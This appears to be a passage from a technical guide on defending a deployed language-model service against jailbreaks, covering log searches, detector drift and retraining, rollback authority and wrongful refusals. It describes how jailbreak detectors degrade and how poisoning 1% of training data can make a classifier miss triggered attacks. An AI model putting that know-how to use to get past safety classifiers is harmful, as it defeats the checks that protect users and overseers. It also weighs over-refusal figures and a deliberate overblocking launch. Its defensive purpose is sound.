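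The scale is for cybersecurity, but an operator can adapt it to other subjects. Active monitoring gives evidence of how broadly an exploit works and how many tries it needs. It can't measure how useful the answers are, so an expert has to compare them with what an attacker could already get elsewhere.

### Searching past logs

Once the operator has confirmed an exploit, it should search stored conversations for earlier attempts to use the exploit, successful or not, as far back as its retention rules allow. The search can reveal when the attacks began, which accounts were involved and what forbidden information the model disclosed.

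Suppose the invented service has 30 days of text, or 30 million requests, and the exploit has appeared in 250 requests a day for the last ten days. An embedding search that finds all 2,500 but wrongly matches 0.1% of the rest would also return about 30,000 harmless requests. If a stronger model reads the matches and wrongly keeps 1% of the harmless ones, about 300 harmless requests remain, and people can check a sample of what it kept. The operator should also recheck its usual grader on the real cases.

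Anthropic had to make a much larger search in 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the filters were inactive on the company's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both blocking and the logging of flagged traffic, so the company had to search the raw transcripts, using Claude Sonnet 5 to read every human message from the period.

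The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams produced 757 of them, deliberate attack exercises produced 378, and the other 62 came from elsewhere. About 95% therefore came from staff or authorized testing, which is a good reason to log the source of every request. A search limited to human messages can miss a harmful answer to an innocent-looking question.

### How quickly detectors become outdated

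Finding a new exploit is only useful if the operator can update its defenses. *JailbreaksOverTime* also measured how much updating helps, using 3,900 attacks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. The researchers trained a detector on the first month of data and tested it on the next nine. With the false positive rate fixed at 0.1%, the share of attacks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

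Each week, they then used the current detector to label new prompts, added these to the training data as if the labels were correct, and retrained the detector. Over the whole period, this reduced misses from about 4% to 0.3%, as low as retraining with correct labels for every prompt. It worked because attacks changed slowly enough for last week's detector to recognize most of this week's.

The method needs enough human-labelled data at the start. When the researchers used only one week of it and retrained monthly, the detector caught 95.6% of attacks at a false positive rate of 0.3%, almost the same as a detector they never updated (95.5%). A sudden new exploit is a more serious problem, because if the detector labels it harmless, the next version will be trained on that mistake. Active monitoring can correct some of these labels. Of the attacks that the retrained detector missed, 57% had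 produced a harmful response, and active monitoring caught 75% of those, or about 43% of all the misses.

These results probably understate how hard the problem is now. The data are three years old and contain only single-turn attacks written by people. About 3,000 of the attacks are random draws from 76 exploits, each combined with different payloads, so a detector could do well by learning to recognize a few dozen texts. The researchers simulated how often people used each exploit, based on votes on a website where users shared exploits. They also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or try to evade it.

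Newer evidence supports the need for updates, but it does not show that a detector can safely label its own training data. From April to June 2026, Sangfor's analysts confirmed each new threat before software generated training examples and retrained the classifier. This process handled 14 of the 15 threats, and people took over the other, an attack in a language with little training data. Each update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process.

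For six of these threats, Ming and colleagues report F1 scores, which fall with both missed attacks and false alarms. The original classifier scored between 22 and 84 out of 100, and the final version scored between 96 and 99. The original scores were low partly because the team chose threats that had got past the classifier. The final version also scored between 92 and 97 on published attacks it had not trained on, so it had learned more than the wording of Sangfor's own traffic.

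### Choosing training examples and keeping attackers out

An operator can start an update after seeing only a few real attacks. *Rapid Response* (2024) found that training a classifier on variations of a few examples substantially reduced attack success, with a modest increase in refusals of harmless requests. The choice of examples also matters, since *DriftGuard* (2026), a study of toxic comments, got better results from a deliberate mixture that included hard cases than from a random balanced sample.

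Retraining a detector only on hard cases can make it worse. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, a detector retrained on the most uncertain half of the data caught 97.8% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%, slightly fewer than one that was never retrained. For a new threat involving gambling, Sangfor's classifier wrongly flagged 8.8% of harmless test prompts after training on hard cases alone. Adding a selection of easy cases reduced this to 1.5%. Sangfor also includes harmless requests written in the style of the exploit in the training data, so that the classifier doesn't learn to block the style itself.

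Attackers can try to corrupt this process. *Rapid Poison* (2026) tested attacks on systems that generate training data from new exploits. Poisoning 1% of the training samples could make a classifier block up to 100% of harmless requests with a chosen feature, or miss up to 96% of attacks that contained a hidden trigger. In one of Sangfor's batches of about 4,000 examples, 1% would be about 40.

Retraining automatically on live traffic is therefore risky, even if it performs well in tests. Sangfor deliberately requires people to confirm each threat before training starts. An operator should also limit how many examples can come from one account, check the generated examples as well as the originals, and test each new version on trusted data that is never used for training.

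### Who may act, and on what evidence

The remedy depends on which of the four causes the operator has found. It should agree on the authority to act in advance, as in this example for the invented service:

| Cause | Response | Who may order it | Sign that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Refusal drift** | Return to the previous version | The engineer on duty | The panel's exploit success rate returns to 10% |
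| **New exploit** | Block it temporarily, update the classifier and search past logs | The safety analyst on duty for the block, and a second person for the new classifier | New payloads and wordings fail |
| **More known attacks** | Limit or suspend the accounts responsible | The abuse team, with a right of appeal | Fewer attempts, with the same success rate |
| **Changed grader** | Restore the old grader and correct the reported rates | The measurement team | Old responses get their earlier labels again |

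A rollback rule should be simple enough to use at night. For example, the engineer could return to the previous version if the panel's success rate exceeds 13% in two consecutive runs within a week of an update. If the normal rate is 10%, even one such result is more than three standard errors above it. A mistaken rollback may deprive users of a new feature for a day, while waiting a day when the violation rate has doubled allows 200 extra violations. It is therefore reasonable to let one person roll back an update but require two to release it again.

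Before rolling back, the engineer should run the refreshed test set on the old version, because the update may have fixed other exploits. The engineer may also have to roll back the filters along with the model, because a probe trained on the new model's activations may give meaningless scores on the old one.

Account suspensions need more caution, since a popular exploit attracts curious people as well as persistent attackers. One attempt might justify a warning, while repeated attempts with harmful payloads might justify a suspension. If attackers open new accounts, the operator has to improve its filter instead.

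An updated classifier needs to detect the new threat without getting much worse at detecting earlier ones. Sangfor releases a new version only if its F1 score is at least 95 on the new threat and has fallen by no more than 5 points on any earlier one. If the score is below 90, Sangfor generates new data again, and if it is between 90 and 95, Sangfor trains the classifier further. After two failures, people take over. Sangfor trains every version from the same base model instead of from the previous version, so it can discard a bad update without carrying its effects forward.

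Sandoval and Topcu tested a repair that takes fewer resources. After an alarm, they collected new labels and refitted only the probe that corrects the classifier's verdicts. They accepted the repair if the system's catch rate was no more than 5 percentage points below its old level and its rate of wrongful blocking was no more than 5 points above. With at most four attempts of 300 labels each, the repair succeeded in 79 of 100 simulated cases. In the other cases, the classifier itself would be retrained.

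That success rate is less impressive than it looks. The repair improved the catch rate in only 44 of the 79 cases, and in many of the others the system had presumably stayed within the limits without it. Each estimate of the catch rate also had a standard error of 3 to 7 points, so a repair could pass or fail by chance. Most importantly, the invented service would refuse about 50,000 more harmless requests every day if wrongful blocking rose by 5 points. An operator with mostly harmless traffic needs a far stricter limit.

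### Checking the fix for wrongful refusals

After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The 99% figure applies only to that technique, so an operator with a similar result should still have testers try wordings and payloads that were not in the training data.

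To find wrongful refusals, the operator can shadow-test the repaired classifier on live traffic. Suppose that in one day it would block 450 requests that the current classifier lets through. Of these, 240 come from the cluster of 250 attacks, and human reviewers judge 200 of the other 210 to be harmless. Those 200 wrongful refusals are only 0.02% of traffic, a rate far too low to detect with the panel's 400 answers to harmless look-alikes. But the classifier fails if the agreed limit is 100 new wrongful refusals a day.

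The operator should also check which users the fix would affect. If 150 of the 200 harmless requests come from the 1,500 people a day who want help with fictional letters, the fix would refuse one in ten of those people. The operator should set the blocking threshold on real users' requests, because Tehabsim and colleagues got too many false alarms from thresholds set on curated prompts.

When the risk is severe, an operator may choose to block too much at first and narrow the filter later. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model with almost all biology requests blocked and redirected to a less capable model. Redirecting requests instead of refusing them meant that users with harmless questions still got an answer. Anthropic then rewrote the rules that define forbidden content, consulted experts and retrained the classifier.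 In August, two months after launch, the new classifier redirected about 85% fewer biology requests in its tests. Anthropic checked that it still generally caught harmful requests, but the announcement gives no miss rate, so the effect on missed attacks is unclear.

After release, the operator should track the cluster separately. If 10 of its 250 daily requests still get past the filter and 80% of those succeed, violations from the exploit should fall from 200 a day to about 8. If violations later rise again, attackers have probably found a new wording.

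### Adding the exploit to the tests

The operator should add the confirmed exploit to its refreshed test set, with several payloads and wordings, and keep it there after the fix. It must keep some of these versions out of the training data. Similarly, when examples of a threat trigger an update, Sangfor leaves them out of the test set for that threat.

The new exploit should not go into the current fixed panel, but it can go into the next one. Suppose 10% of the current panel's usual 1,200 answers to exploit prompts are violations, and the operator adds 100 answers to the new exploit, 80 of which are violations. The panel's success rate would rise to about 15%, even though the system has not changed.
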